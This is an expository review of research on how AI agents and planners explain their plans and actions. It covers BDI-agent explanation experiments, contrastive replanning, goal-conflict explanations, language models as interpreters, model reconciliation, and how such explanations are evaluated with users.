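# How AI systems can explain their plans and actions to users, and how such explanations are judged

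## What is an explanation of a plan or an action, and what do people want from one?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Part of it deals with systems that act, such as robots, software that buys tickets, and programs that carry out long tasks for someone. People who rely on such a system or are affected by it may want to know what it is going to do, what it did, and why. Most researchers use "explanation" to mean an answer to a why-question, the definition Miller (2017) settled on in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications from the social sciences. Miller notes that the word also covers the mental process of finding the causes and the social process of communicating them to someone else. A program can do well at finding causes and still communicate them badly.

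### A bus ticket nobody asked for

In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) gave experiment participants an everyday scenario in which a phone has a software assistant, SAM, that can act without waiting for orders. The phone's owner usually gets home by walking, cycling if a bicycle is available, or taking the bus if there is money for it. One day, as the owner is about to leave, the phone announces that SAM has bought a bus ticket. This surprises the owner, who typically walks or cycles and can press a "please explain" button.

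SAM is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. If it works out those actions beforehand (look for a bicycle, check the balance, buy a ticket, show the way to the stop), the sequence is a plan. An agent can also act without a plan if its designers have trained it to choose each action directly from the current situation (the hour, the weather, the balance), without setting out any later steps. Researchers call such a learned rule a policy. In both cases the software can keep an execution trace, a log of the agent's actions, its calls to other programs and the results it received (no bicycle free, balance sufficient, ticket bought at 16:53). The trace records what SAM did but doesn't explain why, which is what the owner pressed the button to find out.

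Many XAI methods explain one output at a time. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, for example, such a method ranks the applicant's details by how much each contributed to the refusal. Applied to SAM, a method like this might show that the time of day strongly influenced the purchase, which could be true and still leave the owner puzzled. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that a ranking of inputs can reveal what influenced a single action, but not how the action helps the agent towards its longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Buying a bus ticket makes sense because boarding the bus later requires one. When an earlier step brings about a condition that a later step needs, planning researchers call the relation a causal link. They have used causal links for decades to justify individual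 steps in a plan.

The alternatives also differ. A refused loan has one obvious alternative, an approved loan, whereas the alternative to SAM's purchase is a whole other course of action, such as a long walk, with its own drawbacks and risks. Time also passes between deciding and acting. The bus company may cancel the service, or something may happen that the agent's model of the world left out. SAM may then switch plans, and the owner has to understand the switch as well as the original choice. Baier and colleagues add that the agent's goal and its picture of its surroundings can also be hard to convey.

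Researchers nevertheless know much more about explaining single outputs, partly for historical reasons. In the 1970s, doctors using MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections from hand-written rules, could type WHY to find out why it had requested a test result, or HOW to find out how it had reached a conclusion. MYCIN replied with the rules involved. Developers of such "expert systems" long believed that nobody would use them without this ability. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces this history through the 1980s, when Ryszard Michalski proposed that people should be able to read the results of machine learning in natural language, and into the 1990s, when researchers began trying to understand neural networks. Interest then declined, but it revived around a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2016. The label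 XAI generally comes from that programme. According to Baier and colleagues, the programme shaped the priorities of the whole field, and many of the early advances concerned neural networks that classify things, one decision at a time.

### When people ask, and who is asking

SAM could have proposed the ticket, explained why, and let the owner refuse. An explanation given before an action gives the user a chance to stop it. One given during the action helps the user understand surprises, and one given afterwards is a debriefing. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) write that a robot giving a thorough debriefing after an exploration task would have to state the alternatives it considered while planning, which actions it carried out and why, where events departed from the plan, and how it adapted.

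Some agents generate explanations during a task, mainly for their own use. ARTUE, a system that Sado and colleagues review, compares the situation it observes with the one its plan predicted. When the two differ, it infers a hidden fact that would explain the mismatch, then sets a new goal that takes that fact into account. A purely reactive agent, which picks one action at a time and has no model of the world, has no prediction to compare with what it observes.

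Timing also matters to the listener. Miller warns that an agent that explains every decision unprompted may become a distraction, because people are surprised less often as they learn how the system behaves.

As for who asks, Martens and colleagues list developers, managers, users, the people a decision affects, regulators and auditors, and they stress that these groups want different things, some of them incompatible. SAM's developer wants to know which sensor reading or which line of code led to the purchase. The owner wants to know what was wrong with walking. If SAM charges the fare to an employer, the employer is affected without ever having touched the phone, and an investigator looking into a run of unwanted purchases will want the full record. Detail that helps a developer can swamp a user, and a version simple enough for the user may not satisfy a regulator. (Whether any of these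 people can insist on an answer is a legal question.)

People also confuse "Why did the system deny me credit?", which is about the system, with "Why am I not creditworthy?", which is about their finances. Martens and colleagues point out that a model may rely on accurate proxies for the real causes, so a correct answer to the first question can be a poor answer to the second.

### What the social sciences found

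Miller complained that AI researchers had been relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although other disciplines had long studied the question. The finding Miller considers most important is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

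The question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, rather than opening the window, or rather than letting Michael do it. The alternative the asker has in mind is called the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. The philosopher Peter Lipton's requirement is that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. This makes explaining easier because only the differences count. The difficulty for a machine is working out the foil when a user types only "why?". Miller suggests assuming the foil is whatever would have been normal, which for SAM's owner is walking or cycling.

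Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, dispute that every why-question implies a contrast. They hold that some questions are about plain facts, that people ask them mostly from curiosity, and that answering them takes an unbroken chain of causes. Unlike an owner surprised by a ticket, who has a foil in mind, an investigator reconstructing an incident may have none and may need the whole chain.

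Miller's next finding is that people select among causes and almost never expect the complete cause of an event. In an experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants a short story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a drugged teenager's truck hits his car. A later analysis counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in the story. Participants asked to complete an "if only" sentence tended to undo whatever was unusual, which was the route in the version where Mr Jones drove home an unusual way and the early departure in the version where he left work early. The same preference explains why "faulty seals" is a better answer than "oxygen in the atmosphere" to why the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986. Both were necessary for the explosion, but oxygen is present at every launch. People also favour deliberate acts over accidents and natural events as explanations, and they find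 statistics unsatisfying without a cause behind them, so "most people take the bus at this hour" would be a weak reply from SAM.

An explanation that leaves things out can give people a poorer understanding of a system. Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received explanations of a song recommender that varied in completeness and accuracy. Those given accurate and complete explanations understood best how it worked, but they had to put in more effort.

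Finally, explanations are social. They pass knowledge from one party to another, and a good explainer takes into account what the listener already believes. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) analysed 398 explanation dialogues from sources including journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts, Reddit question sessions and Supreme Court hearings. Besides simple questions and answers, listeners asked follow-up questions, explainers asked what a question meant, and people moved from explanation into argument and back when the listener disputed a claim. Users can't have such exchanges with a system that only shows a single paragraph when they press a "please explain" button.

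If explaining is a kind of conversation, as the psychologist Denis Hilton argued, then the ordinary rules of conversation apply to it. The philosopher Paul Grice set these out as four maxims:

- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Together with the point about contrast, they give a workable definition of relevance. A relevant explanation cites true causes of the difference between what happened and what the asker expected, and leaves out what the asker already knows. SAM's owner, for example, already knows that buses require tickets, so the explanation can leave that out.

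### Beliefs, desires and valuings

The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain deliberate behaviour by citing beliefs, desires and what Malle calls valuings, which are statements of liking or preferring something. Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) programming, a long-established way of building agents, uses similar parts. A BDI agent stores the facts it takes to be true, the goals it is pursuing and the courses of action it has committed to. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues used this resemblance to build a mechanism that produces explanations automatically.

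The mechanism works on a tree with a goal at the top, ways of achieving it below, and single actions at the bottom. In the standard example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from the staff kitchen (free but bad, and needs a staff card), from the office of a colleague called Ann (free and decent, but needs Ann to be in) or from a shop (good, but costs money). To explain an action, the program moves up the tree from that action. The goals it passes become desires in the explanation. Conditions that had to hold become beliefs, as do failed conditions that ruled out an alternative. If an alternative was available but the agent didn't take it, the program adds a valuing, which states that the agent preferred one option to the other. When asked why it fetched its own staff card, the agent answers that it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it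 preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Winikoff and Sidorenko used the SAM story to test which of these ingredients people want. They recruited participants through university lectures, emails to students and social media, and analysed 74 responses. Each participant saw five explanations in random order, rated each from 1 to 7 for how believable, acceptable and comprehensible it was, and then ranked all five. A fourth ingredient, the "link", stated that SAM bought the ticket so that the owner could then take the bus.

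| Explanation | What it contained | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | beliefs, desires, valuings, links | middle |
| E2 | beliefs, valuings | top |
| E3 | valuings | middle |
| E4 | beliefs | bottom |
| E5 | beliefs, desires | bottom |

To estimate the effect of each ingredient, they fitted a statistical model that treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the favourite out of five, then the favourite of the remaining four, and so on. Including a valuing raised the odds that people would prefer an explanation by 1002.3%, or about elevenfold. Beliefs raised the odds by 127% and desires by 71.6%, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Links cut the odds by 68.65%. The favourite explanation was longer than two of those it beat, so people did not simply choose the shortest.

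The study's design limits how far these figures generalize. Only E1 contained a link, and it was also the longest explanation, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge this and do not recommend dropping links. The result for valuings may partly reflect the story used. SAM's beliefs, that no bicycle was available and that there was money for the bus, ruled out cycling but not walking. Only the valuing addressed walking, by stating that the bus was quicker and that speed mattered most to the owner. People may have preferred explanations with the valuing because it answered the question they actually had, as Miller's account of contrast would predict.

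A larger study, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* by Kopecka, Such and Luck, fits this reading. In it, 468 people rated explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. Each explanation gave a belief ("It was close to a usual mealtime"), a goal or both, or just restated the action as a baseline. People found explanations with both a belief and a goal the most useful. With SAM, adding the goal to the beliefs did not lift the explanation out of the bottom group, perhaps because anyone can guess that an assistant buying a ticket home is trying to get its owner home. The larger study did not include valuings, so the two studies do not directly conflict.

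*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) then extended the mechanism to use the foil. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the coffee agent now gives two reasons rather than six, namely that it had its own card and that it preferred using it. The program shortens the answer by leaving out everything the two options have in common. On 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of these shorter answers stayed roughly constant once the full explanations exceeded ten reasons.

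Winikoff tested contrastive explanations, which are shorter than full ones, on people recruited online, using scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive ones, and one read none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 on a five-point scale for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. When asked which they preferred, participants chose the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full version, the foil was tossing the pancake instead of using a spatula. Participants had probably been wondering about something else, and the contrastive explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn.

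The group that got no explanation did not differ significantly in trust from either of the other groups. In two scenarios, its members were more confident that the system had acted correctly than the people who had read full explanations. The sample was small. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after dropping 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust. Still, the result challenges the assumption that giving an explanation must be better than giving none.

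### Faithful and plausible

Participants judged sentences about the imaginary phone in the SAM story, so they would have given the same ratings whatever its code contained. Their ratings measure plausibility, the degree to which an explanation seems right to a person, whether or not it is accurate. This was explicit for believability, because participants had to say whether they could imagine a human giving the answer. That question is a small version of the imitation tests that score explanations by how closely they resemble human ones. Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the behaviour.

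A plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. Suppose SAM's code holds a list of ways home, with the bus at the top, and takes the first one that is possible, without considering travel times. The owner presses the button and reads that SAM chose the bus because it was the quickest way home. This is a sensible reason, and the timetable confirms that the bus was quickest, but the explanation is false because speed played no part in the choice. To discover this, someone would have to change the travel times so that walking was faster and see whether SAM still bought the ticket. The faithful explanation is "the bus was first on the list", which most owners would hardly consider a reason. Martens and colleagues give an equivalent case from lending, in which an explanation cites "employment stability" although the model never used it.

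Miller separates explanation from justification, which shows why a decision was good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. "The bus was quickest" is a good justification of SAM's purchase, but the owner may mistake it for an account of how SAM chooses and rely on SAM to pick the quickest route tomorrow. Designers may have a motive to allow this mistake. Miller observes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing explanation may serve better than the most likely one. Martens and colleagues describe how a doctor might act on flawed advice because its explanation agrees with what the doctor already thought.

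BDI agents have an advantage here because the explanation comes from the same tree and stored conditions that governed the action. In Winikoff's 2026 version of the mechanism, however, a valuing such as "it preferred A to B" follows from the fact that both options were open and the agent took A. Unless the designer also records the values behind the choice, which the mechanism allows, the valuing does little more than restate the choice. Valuings were also the part of the explanation that SAM's audience liked best.

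An explanation can be faithful and still mislead, because every explanation leaves something out. Martens and colleagues imagine a woman who has been refused a bank loan. The bank tells her that she would have been approved if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for much less money. It does not mention that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Both statements are true of the model, but she could not learn from the one she received that her sex had made the difference.

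## How can a planning program answer "why this plan and not another?"

A planning program searches for a plan using a written description of the situation, the available actions and the goal. It can use the same description to work out plans it did not choose, which it needs to answer a contrastive question such as "why this plan and not another?"

### What a planning task consists of

Planning researchers describe a problem by its initial state, actions and goals. The initial state is the facts that hold at the start. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The goals are the facts that must hold at the end. For SAM, the phone assistant that bought a bus ticket, the initial state might be that the owner is at work with money but no bicycle, and the goal might be that the owner is at home. Buying a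 ticket requires money, and its effect is that the owner has a ticket. Riding the bus requires a ticket, and its effect is that the owner is at home. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it and all the goals hold after the last action.

The usual notation for such tasks is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Extended versions can express durations, quantities and costs. Checking a plan is easy, because a program can step through it one action at a time, but finding one can take far longer. To prove that no plan exists, a program has to rule out every possible sequence of actions, by exhaustive search or by a general argument. Many answers to "why not?" depend on such a proof, because "that's impossible" is a claim about all plans.

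### Planning again with the user's alternative

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of what people ask about plans. Fifteen people watched videos of plans in three scenarios and asked 168 questions. All but 11 were why-questions, and 151 fell into seven contrastive types that a planner could act on.

| What the user wanted to know | Questions |
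|---|---|
| Why the plan uses an action at all | 75 |
| Why it uses one action in a given situation and not another | 35 |
| Why it leaves an action out | 17 |
| Why two actions come in this order and not the reverse | 10 |
| Why an action falls outside a certain period | 6 |
| Why an action happens at this time and not earlier or later | 6 |
| Why it does not use an action within a certain period | 2 |
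| Something else | 17 |

The participants already knew how the scenarios worked, so newcomers may ask different questions. Krarup and colleagues mention a project to automate drilling in which users began with general questions about the planner's model of the task, then asked about particular actions once they trusted it.

The method that Krarup and colleagues built for these questions is easiest to follow in their warehouse example. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare a shelf before either of them can store anything there. In the planner's solution, which takes 20.003 units of time, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. Since Tom passes the second pallet early on, a user may wonder why Tom doesn't take it. The process then runs as follows:

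1. The user picks a type of question and fills in the action, here "Tom loads the second pallet".
2. The program turns the alternative into a constraint. It adds a new fact, "Tom has loaded the second pallet", makes this fact an effect of the loading action, and adds it to the goals. No plan can now succeed without that action.
3. The original planner solves the altered task.
4. VAL, a standard program for checking plans, confirms that the new plan is valid for the original task too.
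5. The screen shows both plans and their costs, with colours for actions that are new, missing or rescheduled.
6. The user stops there or asks another question about either plan, which can add a further constraint.

The new plan takes 23.502 units, about 3.5 more than the original. It takes longer because only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. Tom has to return to shelf 6 for the pallet after preparing shelf 1, and Jerry waits at shelf 5 until Tom has left. The program does not identify this cause, so the user has to find it by comparing two lists of timed actions.

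An answer of this kind is useful only if the constraint captures what the user meant. When Krarup and colleagues forced Tom to prepare shelf 4, which nobody needed, the planner added a detour to shelf 4 and then carried on as before. In an earlier example, from *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018), a plan uses two trucks to deliver two packages. The user, who would like to keep one truck in reserve, asks why the first package doesn't go in the other truck. When the planner is forced to load it there, it swaps the packages and still sends out both trucks. The user wanted both packages in one truck, but the constraint mentioned only one of them.

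Borgo and colleagues tried replanning from the point just after the user's suggested action, with the other package already in that truck. This produced a one-truck plan that finished at 104 instead of 62, which answers the question. But this method kept every step that came before the suggestion. In a version where one driver started far away, the plan still had that driver walk to the trucks and make both deliveries, although the other driver was already there. This made the alternative look worse than it had to. Planning the parts before and after the suggestion separately removed the walk.

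Another difficulty is that comparing two plans shows how good the first one is but not how the planner arrived at it, so in Miller's terms the comparison is a justification. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot answer questions about the planning process, which is sometimes the real reason for a plan. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, looks at programs that compute a robot's movements. Some of these programs keep improving a path until their time runs out. In one experiment, the planner had ten seconds, and its path to a shelf avoided the side of a table where a user might have expected it to go. Nothing was wrong with the expected path, and the explanation was that the planner would have found it if it had been given 30 seconds.

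Krarup and colleagues found the same thing when they tested 840 randomly generated questions on standard planning problems. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals. In those cases, the answer to "why not do it this way?" would have been that the planner had missed a better plan, so a user's question can lead to a better plan as well as an explanation.

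The median extra planning time was under four seconds for each problem tested, but in 86 of the 840 cases the planner found no alternative plan within its limit of a few minutes. Thirty of these failures came from the 120 questions about why an action was in the plan at all, the type that people had asked most often. When the planner runs out of time, a plan without the action may still exist, but a user who sees no alternative may easily conclude that the action is necessary.

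Krarup and colleagues then gave the system to 20 people, using the warehouse plan. Ten saw the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw only the two plans side by side. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Both groups saw the replanned alternative, so the experiment tested the highlighting, not contrastive explanation itself. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a comparison of 20 people with the test statistic given. Krarup and colleagues seem to have counted each person's several ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty. The ratings record how well people felt they understood the plan, but nobody checked whether they did understand it. In written comments, some participants asked for the logic behind an action, or for an explanation written as a sentence.

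*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web-based tool that applies the same cycle of changing the task and replanning to hybrid domains, which combine discrete actions with continuous change.

### When the goals themselves clash

When no plan can achieve all of a user's goals, one alternative plan doesn't show which goals are incompatible. Planning researchers use two kinds of sets to explain this. A minimal unsolvable subset, or conflict, is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for every smaller subset of it. A minimal correction set, or correction, is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, but restoring any of them would make the task unsolvable again.

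*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a parent who would like to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match are both in the evening, so the parent can't do both, and the only conflict is {cooking, match}. The paper lists {cooking} and {match} as two separate conflicts, but that contradicts its own definition, because the parent can do either one alone. There are two corrections, {cooking} and {match}, because dropping either goal resolves the conflict.

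Every correction contains at least one goal from every conflict, so a program can compute one from the other. If shopping also clashed with the match, there would be two conflicts, {cooking, match} and {shopping, match}. The parent could resolve both by dropping the match, or by dropping both cooking and shopping.

Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks, "Why not cook?" The program looks for conflicts containing only the goal in question and goals the plan already meets, then removes the goal in question and reports what is left. In symbols, if T is the set of goals the plan meets and A is the set the user asks about, the answer consists of the smallest of the sets K \ A, where K is any conflict contained in T ∪ A. Here T is {shopping, match} and A is {cooking}. The conflict {cooking, match} qualifies, and removing cooking leaves {match}, so the answer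 is that the parent can't cook because of the match.

To answer "How could I cook?", the program uses the corrections. It discards any that contain cooking, because they would require the parent to give up cooking. From the others, it removes goals that the current plan already leaves unmet, since the parent would lose nothing more by giving those up. Only {match} remains, so the parent would have to cancel the match to cook. Shopping and the match are worth 4 points together, while shopping and cooking are worth 3, so the parent should keep the current plan.

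The formula for "why not?" also covers two special cases. If no conflict qualifies, the parent can add the new goal without giving up anything. If taking out the goals in question leaves an empty set, those goals conflict with each other, and giving up other goals would not help.

Unlike a comparison of two plans, these answers hold for every possible plan. But they don't explain why goals conflict. The program reports that cooking and the match clash but not that both happen in the evening, so a parent who doesn't see why will have to ask someone else. The number of conflicts can also become a problem, because it can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

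### Language models as interpreters

A parent is unlikely to ask for the minimal correction sets. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore put language models between the user and the planner. They gave the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, four jobs with separate instructions:

- A question suggester proposes up to three questions suited to the current situation.
- A question translator works out which of six types a question belongs to and which goals it concerns. The types came from interviews with future users at a manufacturing company.
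- A goal translator turns new wishes, such as never taking the children shopping, into logical formulas.
- An explanation translator puts the computed answer into ordinary language.

If the parent types "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the question translator turns it into a how-question about cooking. The planning software computes {match}, and the explanation translator turns this into the answer that the parent would need to cancel the sports match. The interface also shows the user its interpretation of the question, so the user can catch a misreading. Follow-up questions that need no new computation go straight to the explanation translator.

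The researchers compared this arrangement with fixed templates, where users picked questions from a menu and received standard sentences. They recruited 131 people online and gave them a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 activities, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Participants had 15 minutes to choose the activities worth the most points in total, and could earn a bonus of up to £5. To reach the best possible score of 27, they had to give up a drink with friends, although it was among the most valuable activities.

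| | Language models (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Mean number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. People using the language models asked half as many questions, but a single question, such as "Can I add anything else?", could trigger many queries to the planning software. On average, their 11.4 questions produced 41.7 queries, so they got more information with less effort. They also gave significantly higher ratings on the two questionnaire items about how helpful the explanations were.

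Fouilhé and colleagues also give some weight to the finding that people in the language-model group who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. This might mean that people who put more effort into the conversation benefit more from it. It might equally mean that more motivated participants both asked more questions and tried harder. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

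The study had other limits. It had no group without explanations, because an earlier study had already found goal-conflict explanations better than none. The researchers left out anyone who never used the explanation interface, so the results may not apply to people who would ignore it. Participants saw which goals were possible but not the plans themselves, and they all worked on the same problem. The researchers computed every conflict in advance, so participants avoided a wait that real users might face. They also switched off the goal translator to give everyone the same goals, which leaves its accuracy unknown.

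The researchers checked the question translator on 100 randomly chosen questions, and it identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most of the errors sent a question down the wrong route, and the user typically had to ask again. The most important gap is that nobody measured whether the last step, the explanation translator, produced correct sentences. With 224 conflicts to draw on, that model often has to select and summarise, and it might leave out the one conflict that matters or describe one that doesn't exist. The planner's proof guarantees only the sets of goals that go into the sentence.

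### Do language models still need the planner?

Fouilhé and colleagues justify this division of labour by arguing that language models cannot reliably carry out complex planning on their own. They cite, among other works, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), but its current version reports the opposite. It tests models on 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains and uses VAL to check every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the strongest conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner, Gemini still solved 231.

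The claim does hold for older models. GPT-4.1, a larger version of the model that Fouilhé and colleagues used, solved only 20 of the 360 tasks. They were therefore right not to let their model do the planning, but they should not have generalized its weakness to all language models.

Performance still varies with the type of problem. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain and 16 of 45 in another, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro puzzles that required digging labelled blocks out of towers and restacking them. It found the shortest possible plans for puzzles with more than 100 target blocks, whereas the conventional planners could not get past about 25. On larger puzzles it began to fail intermittently. When each tower held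 two target blocks whose order mattered, its success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of puzzles it solved in the fewest steps fell from 21% to 10%.

Finding a plan isn't enough for an explanation, however. To say that the parent can't both cook and go to the match, a system must establish that no plan achieves both. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. The models recognised the impossibility in only 8.9% of attempts and wrongly called a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts, so they nearly always tried to produce a plan, whether or not there was one. But these were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, which the researchers chose because they lack built-in step-by-step reasoning, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

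Evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and longer reasoning made models better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly any better at judging which situations the agent could ever reach. However, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports that strong reasoning models detect unsolvable problems well, and that a small model with four billion parameters reached a detection rate of 87.5% after special training.

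Users' ability to check the answers is now a stronger reason to keep a conventional planner than the limitations of language models. VAL can test a proposed plan whoever wrote it, and Corrêa and colleagues used it to discard invalid plans. But a claim that two goals are incompatible comes with no plan to test, so users need a proof instead. Conventional planning tools can provide one, and *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) presents a checker whose own correctness has been formally proved. If a language model could supply a proof that such a checker accepted, it would no longer matter to the parent which program had worked out that dinner and the match don't fit into one evening. Conventional planners also need less computing power. They typically solve these tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while large language models need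 clusters of specialised chips.

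## What if the user and the system have different pictures of the world?

A planner works out its answers from its own description of the task, so they only convince people who would describe the task the same way. Suppose the parent who wants to cook dinner and go to the match thinks the match is in the morning. The explanation "You can't cook because of the match" is true, but it will sound wrong to the parent. Comparing plans won't resolve the disagreement, because the planner evaluates every alternative using its own timetable. The only fact the parent is missing is that the match is in the evening.

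Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University builds explanations out of such facts, a process it calls model reconciliation. The system compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the user's model, then corrects the user's model until the plan makes sense in that model too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) is the fullest account. One of the book's examples is a mobile robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step to someone who doesn't know this, so the explanation tells them that the robot's arm must be tucked before it can move.

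### A floor map with a blocked corridor

Sreedharan and colleagues break down the model of a planning task into small statements, such as "the corridor is clear at the start". Each correction adds one statement to the user's model or removes one. A set of corrections is a complete explanation of a plan if the plan is optimal in the system's estimate of the user's model after the corrections are applied. The smallest such set is called the minimally complete explanation. The definition assumes that the plan is optimal in the system's own model, and it allows only corrections that agree with that model.

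The user doesn't need to name an alternative, because the plan must match or beat every alternative in the corrected model. If the user does name one, the plan only has to beat that one, so the explanation may be shorter.

The group's usual scenario is a robot searching a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on the original floor map. Suppose three corridors lead to the room the robot must reach (the times are invented for illustration).

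| Corridor | Time | On the commander's map | On the robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 4 minutes | clear | blocked by rubble |
| North | 5 minutes | door locked | door unlocked, ceiling collapsed behind it |
| South | 7 minutes | clear | clear |

The robot takes the south corridor, which the commander thinks is three minutes slower than the best route. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) says an explanation should reduce this difference in cost between the plan the user expects and the robot's plan. When the difference reaches zero, the user also sees the robot's plan as optimal.

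The two maps differ in three ways: the rubble, the unlocked door and the collapsed ceiling. The search for the minimally complete explanation starts from the commander's map, where the main corridor is the best route. The program tries each correction alone before trying any pair, so the first set that works is also the smallest. Correcting only the door or only the ceiling leaves the main corridor as the best route. Adding only the rubble makes the south corridor the best route, so the search stops. The robot then tells the commander only that rubble blocks the main corridor.

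In a realistic task this search can be very slow. With n differences there are up to 2ⁿ sets of corrections, and testing each set means finding the best plan in the corrected model. Sreedharan and colleagues speed up the search by first trying corrections that concern the robot's plan or the best rival plan, since others can't change which of the two is better. They also describe a faster version that replaces the full test with simpler checks, such as whether the robot's plan works and the user's expected plan no longer does. This version can't guarantee that the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model.

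Other kinds of explanation would give the commander more or less:

- A model patch explanation lists every difference, here all three.
- A plan patch explanation lists only differences that concern actions in the plan. Here it would be empty, because both maps agree about the south corridor.
- A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that no further true information can undermine.

The last kind matters if the commander later learns that the north door is unlocked. The north corridor then looks like a five-minute route, and the robot's choice seems wrong again. To prevent this, the robot would have to mention the collapsed ceiling as well as the rubble.

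None of these explanations can make a suboptimal plan look optimal. When a planner has missed a better plan, as often happened in Krarup and colleagues' tests, a user who knows everything the planner knows will still rightly see its choice as wrong.

### Doing what the user expects

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by switching to an explicable plan, which is one close to what the observer expects. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a robot that finds rubble on the expected route, clears it and carries on. If clearing the main corridor took ten minutes, the robot's journey would take 14 minutes instead of seven. Sometimes the robot can't do what the user expects, however long it takes.

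An observer may also not know which goal a robot is pursuing, and legible behaviour helps them work it out. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid with three possible destinations. On an ordinary path, all three remain likely for the first few steps, whereas on a legible path the robot turns towards its real destination early. They distinguish this from predictable behaviour, which lets an observer who already knows the goal guess the remaining steps.

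A planner can combine explicable behaviour with explanation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, have it choose the plan and corrections that minimise

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan),

where the plan must be optimal in the corrected model. A high α makes detours expensive, so the robot takes its best route and explains more. In their demonstration, a low α led the robot to clear a passage and make one correction, while a higher α led it to take its best route and make three.

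The group's experiment with simulated robots, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), gives average figures for this trade.

| Type of plan | Corrections needed | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | none | 16 |

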